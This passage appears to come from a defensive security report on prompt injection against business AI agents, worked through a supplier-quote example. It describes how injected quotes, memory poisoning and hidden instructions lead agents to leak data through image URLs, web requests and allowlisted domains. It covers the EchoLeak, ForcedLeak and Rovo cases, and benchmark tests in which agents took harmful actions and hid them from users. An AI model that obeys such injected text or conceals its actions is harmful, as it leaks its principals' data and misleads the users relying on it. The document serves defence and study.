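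Nobody can compute these functions exactly. Siu and colleagues call them oracles and describe finding I, the inputs that caused an action, as an open problem in interpretability. The definition is therefore a standard for judging cases and defences rather than a defence that a company can deploy.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a supplier quotes 40 euros for a part but intends to charge 55, and the intake agent ranks the quote first. The quote is a lie, but it contains no instruction, so it is not an injection on the ordinary definition. The framework from Siu and colleagues reaches the same conclusion less directly. It counts an input as an instruction if the input caused an action, which they concede turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no question. The false price caused the ranking, so it counts as an instruction. The only reason it is not an injection is that, given what the agent has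 seen, putting the cheapest offer first serves the task. The distinction matters in practice because even a model immune to injection would still accept the false price, so the manufacturer needs to compare the invoice with the quote.

An employee tells the intake agent to handle quotes according to the purchasing policy, which requires rejecting any quote without a delivery date. Under the framework, the agent should correctly obey, because rejecting such quotes serves its assigned task, even if the company never authenticated the file. If an intruder adds a line telling the agent to send all bids to an outside address, obeying it does not serve the task, and the framework correctly classifies this as an injection. But suppose the added line exempts one supplier from the price comparison. The agent relies on the policy to know how to handle quotes properly, and the evidence for H_a includes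 the record of the run, which contains the altered policy. The framework provides no way to judge the action independently of the document.

Suppose the manufacturer's intake agent receives the message "please update our bank details". Real suppliers send this request when they change banks, but thieves send it too. Under the formal definition, whether the message is an injection depends on how the manufacturer described the agent's task. If the task is to compare quotes, the message is an injection because starting a change of account does not serve that task. The same message is not an injection if the task is to deal with suppliers' requests, even when a thief wrote it.

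Siu and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a recipe website tells a cooking assistant which payment card to use. They call this a violation, even though paying for ingredients serves the task, because only the authenticated user may choose the card. Yet their formula allows the website's instruction, because its condition on sources is met if the source is authenticated *or* H_a = 1. The formula already requires H_a = 1 of every secure action, so the condition on sources can never fail on its own. For bank details, their written explanation is a better guide than the formula. H_a has the same value whether the supplier or the thief sends a given sentence, so somebody has to confirm the change with a source the manufacturer trusts.

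This also means attack B comes in two versions. In the first, which is prompt injection, the attacker writes text that poses as the manufacturer's finance department and tells the agent that the new account needs no checking. In the second, which is not prompt injection, the attacker just pretends to be the supplier and asks politely. Better resistance to injection helps only against the first. The framework doesn't cover either version beyond the intake agent, because it models a single agent acting for one user. Siu and colleagues leave open how authority passes when one agent hands a task to another, as the intake agent does when it contacts the records agent.

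### Entry points in a workflow

Any text that enters an agent's context window can carry an injection. In the supplier example, the places to check include these:

| Entry point | Who can write there | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Anyone who has the address | The body of a quote, or older messages copied below it |
| Web forms | Anyone who can open the page | A "delivery notes" field that the agent later reads as part of a company record |
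| Tickets | Outsiders, or employees who copy their words | A complaint that a clerk pastes into the helpdesk system |
| Attachments | The sender | Invisible text in a PDF, or text inside an image |
| Tool results | Anyone who can edit what the tool fetches | A web page about a supplier, or a comment in its register entry |
| Tool descriptions | Whoever provides the tool | The explanation of what a currency converter does |

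Forms and tickets are easy to overlook because the company's own software delivers the text. When an agent reads it, a stranger's text may be stored in a database next to entries that employees wrote. Attachments make instructions easier to hide. David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the recruiter's AI to approve it. Greshake and colleagues placed instructions in an image. They also described staged attacks, in which a short first instruction makes the model fetch a longer one from elsewhere, so a filter on incoming mail would scan only the short one.

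An agent reads tool descriptions before any message arrives. The model knows what a tool does only from the description in its context, which Greshake and colleagues put in the initial prompt of the applications they built. Whoever writes the description is in effect writing part of the agent's instructions. A manufacturer that connects its agents to an outside company's tool should treat the tool's description as untrusted content, as it should treat messages from a supplier's agent.

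### Memory poisoning

An injection normally loses its effect when the task ends and the program clears the context window. It can last longer if the agent keeps notes. Greshake and colleagues gave their mock assistant a simple store for notes and exposed it to an injection that told it to save part of the attack there. After they reset the assistant, it behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the note and followed the injected instructions again. The payload only made it talk like a pirate, but an attacker could have used any other instruction.

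In memory poisoning, the text an agent stores need not be a command. In an example from Siu and colleagues, a malicious document leads an agent to note that a user named Alice has temporary administrator rights. Days later, Alice asks for a database she isn't authorized to see, and the agent gives her access. Alice is properly logged in, and her request contains nothing deceptive.

Suppose the intake agent keeps notes on each supplier. In March, a supplier's quote leads the agent to record that the supplier is entitled to see competing offers. In June, the same supplier sends an innocent question about how its latest bid compares, and the agent answers with its rivals' prices. An investigator who reads the June messages will find no injection, because the agent relied on its own note. Unless the system recorded where that note came from, it will look like the manufacturer's instead of the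 supplier's. Tests can miss this too. Siu and colleagues point out that current benchmarks typically reset an agent's context between tasks, so an attack planted in one task cannot take effect in the next.

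## How often current models follow injected instructions

The usual measure of a model's susceptibility is the attack success rate, the share of cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. A case may be a single attempt or a whole test scenario, and the two can produce very different rates for the same model. In a public competition whose results appeared in March 2026, 0.5 percent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but at least one attempt succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

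### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of a competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 indirect prompt injection attempts against 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 succeeded. The security company Gray Swan organised the competition with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

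Each of the 41 scenarios started in the middle of an agent's task and let the participant write in one place, such as an email, a comment in a code file or a panel on a web page. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent mail. The participant writes a fake marketing email that must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Eighteen scenarios involved tools such as email, fifteen involved programming, and in eight the agent operated a computer through screenshots.

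In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of the injection or of what the agent had done. A program checked the action, and a second judge scored the reply from 0 to 10 against written criteria, with a pass mark of 7. Seven scenarios counted only the action, and two counted only the reply.

The published rates count only attempts in which the model both took the harmful action and concealed it, so they are lower than the rates at which models took the action. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest published rate, 8.5 percent of attempts. It took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest published rate, concealed the action in about a quarter of the cases in which it took it. For payments, how often the model takes the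 action matters more, because the money is sent whether or not the agent mentions it, although concealment becomes important when a person has to approve what the agent reports.

The success rate also depends on whether it is measured per attempt or per submission, because participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging. Successes made up 3.2 percent of all attempts but 12.8 percent of the 67,634 submissions. The success rate was highest in the tool scenarios, which are closest to the supplier example, at 4.8 percent of attempts, compared with 2.5 percent in programming.

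Participants saw the whole conversation before they wrote and knew exactly which action to aim for. A supplier writing to an unfamiliar intake agent has neither advantage, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single message. That is only partly right, because the average includes clumsy attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker does better. The researchers also report that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results.

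### Newer models on a fixed set of attacks

Developers have since replaced most of those 13 models, and some of the newer ones resist injected instructions much better. Gray Swan and its partners built a benchmark with 28 new scenarios and kept 1,130 attacks that worked across several models. Anthropic used it in the system card, or safety test report, for Claude Opus 5. Attackers succeeded against Opus 5 0.2 percent of the time with a single attempt and 2.0 percent of the time within 15 attempts. Within 15 attempts, they succeeded 5.5 percent of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8, 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark, and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

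Anthropic was testing its own models alongside others, but the set-up did not obviously favour them. Anthropic ran its own models without additional safeguards and ran the others through their public services, which may have had safeguards.

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. 三村's *Anthropic「Claude Opus 5.5」公開* (2026), an article on a Japanese security news site, reports that Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the lowest attack success rates on Gray Swan's test among the models Anthropic listed. However, the card's summary says that in one respect Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow malicious instructions. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) identifies the weak point as text that staff paste in themselves. Anthropic's guide for developers,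 *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, also warns that the model may follow instructions inside pasted text, and tells developers to mark such text.

This exception matters in an office, where a purchasing clerk might paste a supplier's email into a chat with the intake agent. If the agent had fetched the email with a tool, the program would have marked the text as tool output. The pasted text instead arrives as part of the user's message, which the model has been trained to obey, so the good results for web pages and tools don't apply to it.

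### Business tasks and cheaper models

PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* gives a less comfortable picture. PromptArmor, a security vendor, took tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and added attacks modelled on ones its own researchers had found. An agent might have to analyse a bond portfolio and recommend a trading strategy, for example, while the attacker tries to steal data or manipulate a system. The results for some of the 22 models were:

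| Model | Attack success rate, by test case | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Beam 1.0 | 72.9% | ±6.3 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error of neighbouring models near the top overlap, so the order of the first few is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be due to chance.

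Opus 5 has a rate of 10 percent on FrontierBreach and 0.2 percent on Gray Swan's benchmark. Even if each FrontierBreach case allowed five attempts, that would raise a 0.2 percent rate to at most 1 percent, so the attacks and tasks must account for most of the difference. PromptArmor sells protection against prompt injection, so it has a reason to build a test that models fail, and it advertises its high attack success rates as a strength. But attackers also look for whatever works, so the vendor's motive alone doesn't make the higher number wrong. An attack success rate depends on the attacks as well as the model, and companies should be suspicious of anyone who quotes it as a property of the model alone.

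Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, illustrates the difference between prompt injection and jailbreaking. According to the Reflection Team's *BEAM MODEL TECHNICAL REPORT* (2026), Beam refuses or deflects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, which Reflection presents as a leading result among comparable open-weight models. On FrontierBreach, attacks still succeeded in nearly three quarters of cases.

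Price also matters, because a company that processes thousands of routine emails has good reason to use a cheap model. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarises a test of 27 models in which the injected text presented a forbidden action as a necessary part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the action at an average rate of 0.603, and the 15 flagship models at 0.189. The averages are reported without confidence intervals, and individual models varied widely. The cheaper models GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5 Air attempted the action every time, while the flagship Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

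Some of those cheap models are old, and the gap may be narrowing. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, October 2026) reported a marked improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5. A buyer still has to check the model that will read the mail, because good results for a developer's flagship are weak evidence of how its budget model will perform.

### Repeated attempts

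An attacker who fails can usually write again. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently had a 0.2 percent chance of succeeding against Opus 5, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be 1 − 0.998¹⁵, or about 3.0 percent. Anthropic measured 2.0 percent. Rounding alone does not explain the difference, because even a true rate of 0.15 percent, the lowest that rounds to 0.2, would give 2.2 percent.

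The formula assumes that every scenario is equally hard. Suppose instead that 27 of the 28 scenarios are impossible to break and that attempts in the remaining one succeed 5.6 percent of the time. The average over all scenarios is still 0.2 percent per attempt. Fifteen attempts have about a 58 percent chance of breaking the weak scenario and no chance of breaking the others, so the average chance of success is 58 percent divided by 28, or about 2.1 percent. Extra attempts don't help in the other 27 scenarios, and in the weak one some come after the attacker has already succeeded.

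This holds in general. If scenario i has rate pᵢ, the overall figure is the average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ over all scenarios. Because that curve flattens as pᵢ rises, the overall figure for a given average rate is highest when all scenarios have the same rate.

Real rates may be less lopsided than in this example, but one of Anthropic's other tests comes close. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.54 percent of the 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, all in the same scenario. If the attacker had been equally likely to succeed in every scenario, it would probably have succeeded at least once in about nine of them.

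The formula and the measurements differ more for weaker models. The Claude Opus 4.5 figures come from an earlier Gray Swan test, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
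| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 37.6% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

For a company, the number of successful attacks may matter more than the chance of a first one. Suppose the manufacturer's intake agent receives 1,000 hostile messages a year, each as good as an average attack in the Gray Swan benchmark. At the benchmark's success rates per attempt, the expected number of successful attacks is 2 a year with Opus 5, 5 with Opus 4.8 and 31 with GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are likely too high for ordinary hostile mail, most of which is probably cruder than the attacks Gray Swan selected because they worked, but they may be too low for a determined thief.

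The expected value of 2 may also be a poor guide to how many incidents a single company should prepare for. In the lopsided example, a manufacturer whose purchasing process resembled the weak scenario would suffer 56 successful attacks a year, and one whose process resembled any of the other 27 would suffer none. Across 28 companies, one for each scenario, the average would still be 2. A manufacturer can learn which kind of company it is only by testing its own workflow, not from a published average.

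### Attackers who adapt

A fixed test set contains attacks already written, often against older models. Developers can train their models to resist those attacks and others like them. A real attacker starts with the defence already in place, tries a message, studies the response, and rewrites the message until it works.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) describes tests of defences against adaptive attacks, which are adjusted to the defence they target. According to Dziemian and colleagues, these attacks easily got past defences that had reported attack success rates of zero. In spring 2026, some developers still did not publish results for adaptive attacks. According to VentureBeat, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 reported tests of known attacks in a single setting and gave no figures for repeated attempts, while Google published no injection test for its Gemini 3 models.

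Anthropic ran both kinds of test. A single attack from the fixed Gray Swan set succeeded against Opus 4.8 only 0.5 percent of the time. When professional testers attacked the same model in 129 web-browsing environments, with ten attempts in each, they succeeded in 81 environments and in 31.5 percent of attempts. Against Opus 5, they succeeded in 11 environments and in 3.7 percent of attempts, which is still many times the rate for the fixed set against that model. The browsing tasks differ from the Gray Swan scenarios, so adaptation explains only part of the gap.

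The two models rank differently on the two tests. On the fixed set, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6 percent of cases against Claude Mythos 5 and 5.9 percent against Claude Sonnet 5. In the browser, 29.7 percent of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and less than 1 percent against Sonnet 5. A manufacturer that had used the fixed set to choose between them for browsing suppliers' websites would have chosen the more vulnerable model.

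A model can pass a test that uses only crude injections and still follow the same request when it is worded differently. Mellafe Zuvic also reports results for a crude injection that asked for the same action without presenting it as part of the task. Gemma 3 12B never attempted the action under the crude wording, but attempted it in 57 percent of cases when it was presented as part of the task. For Mistral Large, the rate rose from 3 to 46 percent.

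Attackers who find an attack that works on a strong model can often reuse much of it elsewhere. Dziemian and colleagues tested successful attacks from the competition on the other models. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time against each of the others. Attacks that had broken the weak Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, worked with small changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

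Real attackers also have disadvantages that testers don't. Anthropic points out that attackers usually don't know how the target is set up, and that every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice them. In the supplier example, not knowing the setup is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the supplier can learn from each of the intake agent's replies and can practise on the same model if it guesses which one the manufacturer uses.

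Additional safeguards considerably reduce how often attacks succeed. When Anthropic repeated the browser test with one program screening what Opus 5 read and another blocking dangerous actions, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.2 percent. The ten attempts in each environment are not really independent, so the true rate could be higher than that.

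### From an attempt to a loss

Most of these figures count what an agent tried to do in a simulated setting. In the 27-model test, an attack counted as successful if the model issued a forbidden call, even though the test program stopped the call from reaching anything real, so Mellafe Zuvic calls the result an attempt rate, not a breach rate. In a related test, a message in the style of business email compromise asked two of the cheaper models to make an unauthorised payout. Both tried in all ten trials, and a check outside the model blocked every payout.

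In a real workflow, attack B causes a loss only if the message gets past the mail filter and misleads two agents in turn, and the real supplier sends an invoice before anyone notices. If the intake agent passes on one hostile request in 50, and half of those lead to a payment, one message in 100 costs the manufacturer money. Attack A needs only one mistake, because sending the reply discloses the rivals' bids.

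The calculation can also underestimate the risk, because prompt injection benchmarks do not cover every way of deceiving an agent. A model that resisted every attack in the tests described here could still forward a thief's polite request to change a bank account.

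## Data exfiltration through permitted channels

A model that follows an injected instruction does not always leak something. An agent that reads only public web pages has no secrets to give away, and an agent that cannot reach anyone outside the company has no way to deliver them. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three capabilities that let an attacker steal data when a single agent has them all:

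- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out.

Exfiltration by an agent becomes possible where these conditions meet. In the supplier example, the intake agent's role combines all three.

### The trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison wrote for people who connect tools from different sources, for example through MCP, and advised them to avoid the combination entirely. Four months later, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned the idea into a rule for developers. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

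- It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a record or a bank balance. A new session begins when the agent restarts with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must not work autonomously. A person has to approve its actions, or the developer needs "another reliable means of validation".

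Willison's conditions describe data theft, while Meta's properties also cover harmful actions. Suppose the payments agent read suppliers' emails but could not see confidential data. The trifecta would be incomplete, but the agent would still need supervision under Meta's rule because the payment system is sensitive and a transfer changes state.

Meta is also more flexible than Willison, who considers removing one of the three conditions the only reliable protection against this kind of theft. Meta accepts all three under supervision and lets an agent's properties change as it works. An agent might search the web, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Counting the conditions by session has a weakness if the agent keeps notes, because a poisoned note carries over into later sessions. A company that applies the rule has to treat such notes as untrustworthy input.

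The intake agent fails both tests, which is a useful warning to have before deployment. Removing one of the conditions is harder. Meta discusses an email assistant that a spam message tells to forward the contents of the inbox, and offers a remedy for each property. Applied to attack A, the remedies work out as follows:

| What the agent loses | Change to the intake agent | Effect on attack A |
|---|---|---|
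| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail only from trusted senders | None, unless the manufacturer stops reading bids, because the attacker is a bidder |
| Private data | It sees only the bid of the supplier it is writing to | Stops the attack, but the agent can no longer compare offers |
| Free communication | It writes only to trusted recipients | None, because the supplier is the proper recipient |
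| Free communication | A person checks each reply before it goes out | Stops the attack if that person notices the rivals' prices |

Restricting the intake agent to one supplier's bid looks the most promising. The manufacturer could have a separate agent compare the offers without any contact with suppliers, and let the intake agent write each reply in a session that contains only that supplier's quote. But the intake agent still needs the result of the comparison. If the comparing agent writes it as free text, a hostile quote can lead it to include the rivals' prices, which the intake agent may then copy into the reply. Limiting the comparing agent's output to "accept", "reject" or "ask for a better price" would prevent it from passing on those prices.

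### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the company Aim Security, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak an employee's data. Copilot answers questions by searching the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can send mail to someone who does. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes the attack from the finders' side:

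1. The attacker sends an email, from any address. Microsoft's filter for injected instructions misses it because the wording addresses the human recipient and never mentions an AI.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question, and the search returns the email. To make this likely, Aim Labs divided one long email into sections on common topics, such as onboarding and leave of absence, and repeated the instructions in each.
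3. Copilot follows the instructions, picks the most sensitive item in its context and writes it into the web address of an image.
4. The employee's browser tries to load the image and thereby sends out the address with the secret inside.

Two more safeguards should have prevented the last steps. Copilot removed external links from its answers, but it failed to remove those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Teams service that would fetch any address on the browser's behalf, so the browser's request reached the attacker through Microsoft. The attacker also wrote in the email that its reader should never refer to it, which kept it out of the sources that Copilot cited.

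The permission checks all passed because the employee was entitled to the files, Copilot searched with the employee's rights, and the browser contacted an approved domain. Ravia writes that, to the best of the team's knowledge, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack. "Zero-click" means that nobody has to click anything, although the employee does have to ask Copilot a question that brings up the email.

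Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published it in June in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-32711. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) mentions that Copilot now strips the overlooked kind of link, and embedded images, from incoming external content. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, but it scored 7.5 in the US government's vulnerability database.

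Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case in which someone used a prompt injection to steal data from an AI product in real use. Researchers carried out the theft as a test. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, Microsoft stated that nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected.

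### ForcedLeak

Salesforce sells software for keeping customer records, and its Agentforce platform lets AI agents work with those records. The Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its website where anyone can submit a sales enquiry to the database. On 28 July 2025, security researchers at Noma Labs told Salesforce that an attacker could use such an enquiry to extract other people's records. According to their report, which Nytro (2025) reposted as *ForcedLeak*, most fields in the form held 40 or 80 characters, too few for an attack, but the description field held 42,000.

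The attacker fills in the enquiry form and waits for an employee to ask the agent to look at the enquiry, answer its questions and draft a reply. One question asks for the email addresses of everyone else who has made an enquiry, and another asks for an image whose web address includes that answer. The agent looks up the records, and loading the image sends the email addresses to the attacker, as in EchoLeak. Noma extracted only email addresses, but says sales plans and internal communications are also at risk.

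Salesforce also had a list of domains from which images could load. One domain on the list had expired, and Noma bought it for five dollars. The attack therefore passed every check, because the employee was allowed to use the agent, the agent was allowed to query the records, and the destination was still on the list despite its change of owner.

Salesforce recovered the domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* reported that the new rule applied from 8 September 2025 and that administrators had to list every external domain their agents needed. In August, Salesforce had also begun to require a person's confirmation before agents took some standard actions, such as cancelling an order or updating a customer's contact details. Salesforce's *Security Advisories* give prompt injection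 as the reason, without mentioning Noma. Noma published its findings on 25 September and reported no theft from a customer. Despite its headline, SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft* describes only what attackers could have done.

### Atlassian Rovo

Rovo is an AI agent for Atlassian's products, which include Jira, where teams track their tasks, and Confluence, where they keep documents. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a test in which an employee uploads a guide to managing tasks and asks Rovo to organise some tickets. Hidden instructions in the guide make Rovo search the tickets and documents, append what it finds to a web address, and open that address with its tool for retrieving web pages. The attacker then reads the data in the website's log. An attacker could also plant the instructions in a support ticket or a connected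 outside service, and could extract anything the agent can access, including data in those services.

The employee was allowed to access the data, and Rovo was allowed to use the tool without approval. An organisation can switch off web search for Rovo, but this did not stop the attack because it removed only the search and left the tool that opens the results.

PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on 23 May 2026. Atlassian thanked it and assigned a case number. PromptArmor published its findings more than two months later because, despite several reminders, it had heard nothing more and Rovo was still vulnerable. Its account does not mention any theft from a customer.

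The companies that found these flaws sell protection for AI systems, which gives them a reason to stress the danger. Still, Microsoft and Salesforce confirmed the flaws in their products by fixing them, and Willison's list of products with similar leaks includes more than a dozen, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023. This is strong evidence that such leaks are possible in real products. Evidence of actual thefts is missing, but victims may not notice them. For example, an employee who reopened the chat with Rovo saw the suggested changes to the tickets and no trace of the attack.

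Microsoft, Salesforce and Atlassian had all provided some control over outgoing data before researchers examined their agents. An administrator who checked these agents against the Rule of Two might have concluded that they could not communicate externally. The rule helps only if the person applying it knows every channel through which an agent can send data out.

### The ways out

Published guidance provides little help with finding these leaks. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks on their coverage of 193 threats. Data leakage averaged 1.34 on a three-point scale, the second-lowest of nine categories, where they expected an average of at least 2. They drew up the list of threats with the help of generative AI and had an expert review it, so the score depends partly on how sensible the list is.

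**Images and links.** A program that displays an agent's answer usually loads the images in it automatically, which lets the agent send data even if it has no tool for doing so. Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot, for example, could not send emails on its own. Links work similarly but need someone to click them.

A company can block these addresses selectively. Glean, which sells workplace AI software, offers a filter that keeps a link if a trusted tool returned it, it is on a trusted domain, or the user supplied it. The filter treats all other links as untrusted, including any the model invented. Stolen data usually travels in an address composed for that purpose, so the filter catches it without blocking every unfamiliar website.

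An attacker could get around a ban on invented addresses by including 1,024 ready-made links in a quote and having the agent choose one. The choice conveys ten bits of information (1,024 = 2¹⁰), enough to reveal any whole-euro price below 1,024 euros. Glean's rule also covers this case if the manufacturer does not trust the tool that fetched the quote or the domain the links lead to.

**Web requests.** An agent with a browsing tool can contact the attacker's website itself, as Rovo did. In an attack called ShadowLeak, hidden instructions in an email made ChatGPT's Deep Research agent search a Gmail inbox and visit an address containing what it found. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the request left from the provider's servers, so the user's browser and the company's monitoring of its computers may show no sign of it. The attack succeeded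 every time in repeated controlled tests. Meta recommends that an agent with access to private data visit only addresses that trusted sources have returned, and none that it has constructed.

Many business agents send email as part of their job, so attackers can use it to extract data without tricks involving images or web addresses. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks in Microsoft and Salesforce AI* (2026) summarises findings by Capsule Security, which showed that attackers could extract company data through public forms connected to Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. Claw Times reported that Salesforce responded by requiring human confirmation by default when an agent acts by email. Microsoft had patched its product in January 2026, but Capsule found that the patch did not fully prevent the leak.

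**Records that outsiders can see.** An agent can also leak data by writing it where the attacker is allowed to look. Willison describes a single tool that let agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, read problem reports that anyone could file, open private projects, and propose changes that exposed the private material. A supplier portal creates the same risk. If the intake agent puts private data in a comment on a supplier's ticket, the log shows an edit to an internal record, and the supplier reads the comment at the next login. A filter on outgoing mail or web traffic would not catch this, because the company's own portal delivers the data to a properly logged-in user.

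### Approved destinations

Vendors usually fix these leaks by stopping the agent from sending data out, which Willison considers the easiest condition to remove. They often use an allowlist, which limits the agent to sending data to approved destinations. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* describes a strict version, in which the agent's web addresses stay hidden until an administrator approves them. An attacker who controls only their own server then receives nothing, even if the agent follows every instruction in the message.

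The protection depends on what the approved destinations do with a request. In EchoLeak, an approved Teams service passed the request on. In June 2026, Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) described another flaw in Copilot, which could let an attacker steal emails, files and login codes if an employee clicked one link. The request went through Microsoft's search engine Bing, according to TechRadar. Bing's domain was on the list of approved image sources that Ravia had published a year earlier. Microsoft has since patched the flaw.

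Approving a whole domain can also allow data to reach sites that outsiders control. Microsoft's list of approved domains included every site under sharepoint.com, where any customer can create one. In an earlier version of EchoLeak, Aim Labs sent the data through the attacker's own SharePoint site, although the employee first had to accept an invitation to it.

Administrators can repair such lists by approving exact addresses instead of whole domains, excluding services that forward requests, and watching for domains that expire. None of these fixes would stop an attacker who has stolen an approved integration's access token and uses it to read the data without going through the agent.

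In attack A, the supplier is correctly on the list because the manufacturer does business with it, and the agent's reply goes to the right recipient. A stricter list that let the agent write only to the supplier it is answering would prevent an outsider from diverting the bids to another address. It would not stop this attack, because the supplier that asked for the bids is the one stealing them. Removing that supplier from the list would stop the leak, but it would also stop the purchase.

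Attack A depends on what a message contains, but an allowlist controls only where it goes. The manufacturer needs a rule that lets this supplier receive its own prices and delivery dates but nobody else's. A program can enforce this rule only if it can trace each piece of the reply to its source, for example through labels that stay attached to the data. More broadly, OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there.

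### Leaks through explanations

A supplier that loses an order may reasonably ask why. Calvanese and colleagues consider the ability to explain decisions a prerequisite for deploying agents in business processes. Their manifesto describes a privacy paradox, in which a good explanation may reveal the confidential information behind the decision. Suppose a supplier quotes 54 euros for a part, and the intake agent truthfully explains that this was 8 percent above the lowest offer. Without any prompt injection, the supplier can divide 54 by 1.08 and learn that a rival quoted 50 euros.

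A supplier that can keep asking questions can work out a rival's price even if the replies leave out the figures. Suppose it knows that the lowest rival bid is a whole number of euros from 41 to 72, which leaves 32 possibilities. It submits a revised quote of 56.50 euros and asks whether this is now the lowest. A yes means the rival's price is at least 57 euros, and a no means it is at most 56. Either way 16 possibilities remain, and four more answers identify the exact price. The manufacturer can prevent this by limiting the number of revised quotes or by withholding rank until bidding closes.

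The purchasing manager needs a fuller explanation than the supplier does, including the competing prices, because otherwise nobody can check the agent's decision. If the agent writes one explanation for both readers, or stores its reasoning in a ticket that the supplier can open, the supplier can read the manager's version. The manufacturer could instead have the agent write the supplier's explanation in a session that contains only that supplier's quote, the published criteria and the outcome. The agent could then tell the supplier that its delivery time was two weeks too long or, if the supplier lost on price, only that another offer was lower.

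## Compromised external agents

A supplier can leave that kind of questioning to its AI agent, which can keep up a conversation for days and adapt each message to the last reply. A compromised external agent is one that another party runs and that serves an attacker, who may have taken it over or built it for the purpose. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou et al., 2026) likewise counts both an agent that is hostile when it joins a group and one that turns hostile later, for example through prompt injection. The supplier may therefore be a victim too. If a stranger's email misleads the supplier's agent, that agent can pass the attack on to the manufacturer.

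### Impostors, tools, stolen credentials and hard bargainers

A supplier's compromised agent passes a proper identity check because it really is the supplier's agent. The same check exposes an impostor that pretends to be that agent, for instance by publishing an agent card with a nearly identical name.

A malicious tool server can also return hostile text, but Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that MCP servers generally handle each call in isolation and do not run on an AI model. An agent at the other end of an A2A connection can remember the whole exchange and work out what to try next. This is a difference of degree, since a tool's owner could put a model behind it.

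Someone who steals a credential, such as an access token, can send requests directly to the system that accepts it. This doesn't require an agent, so no model has to read anything.

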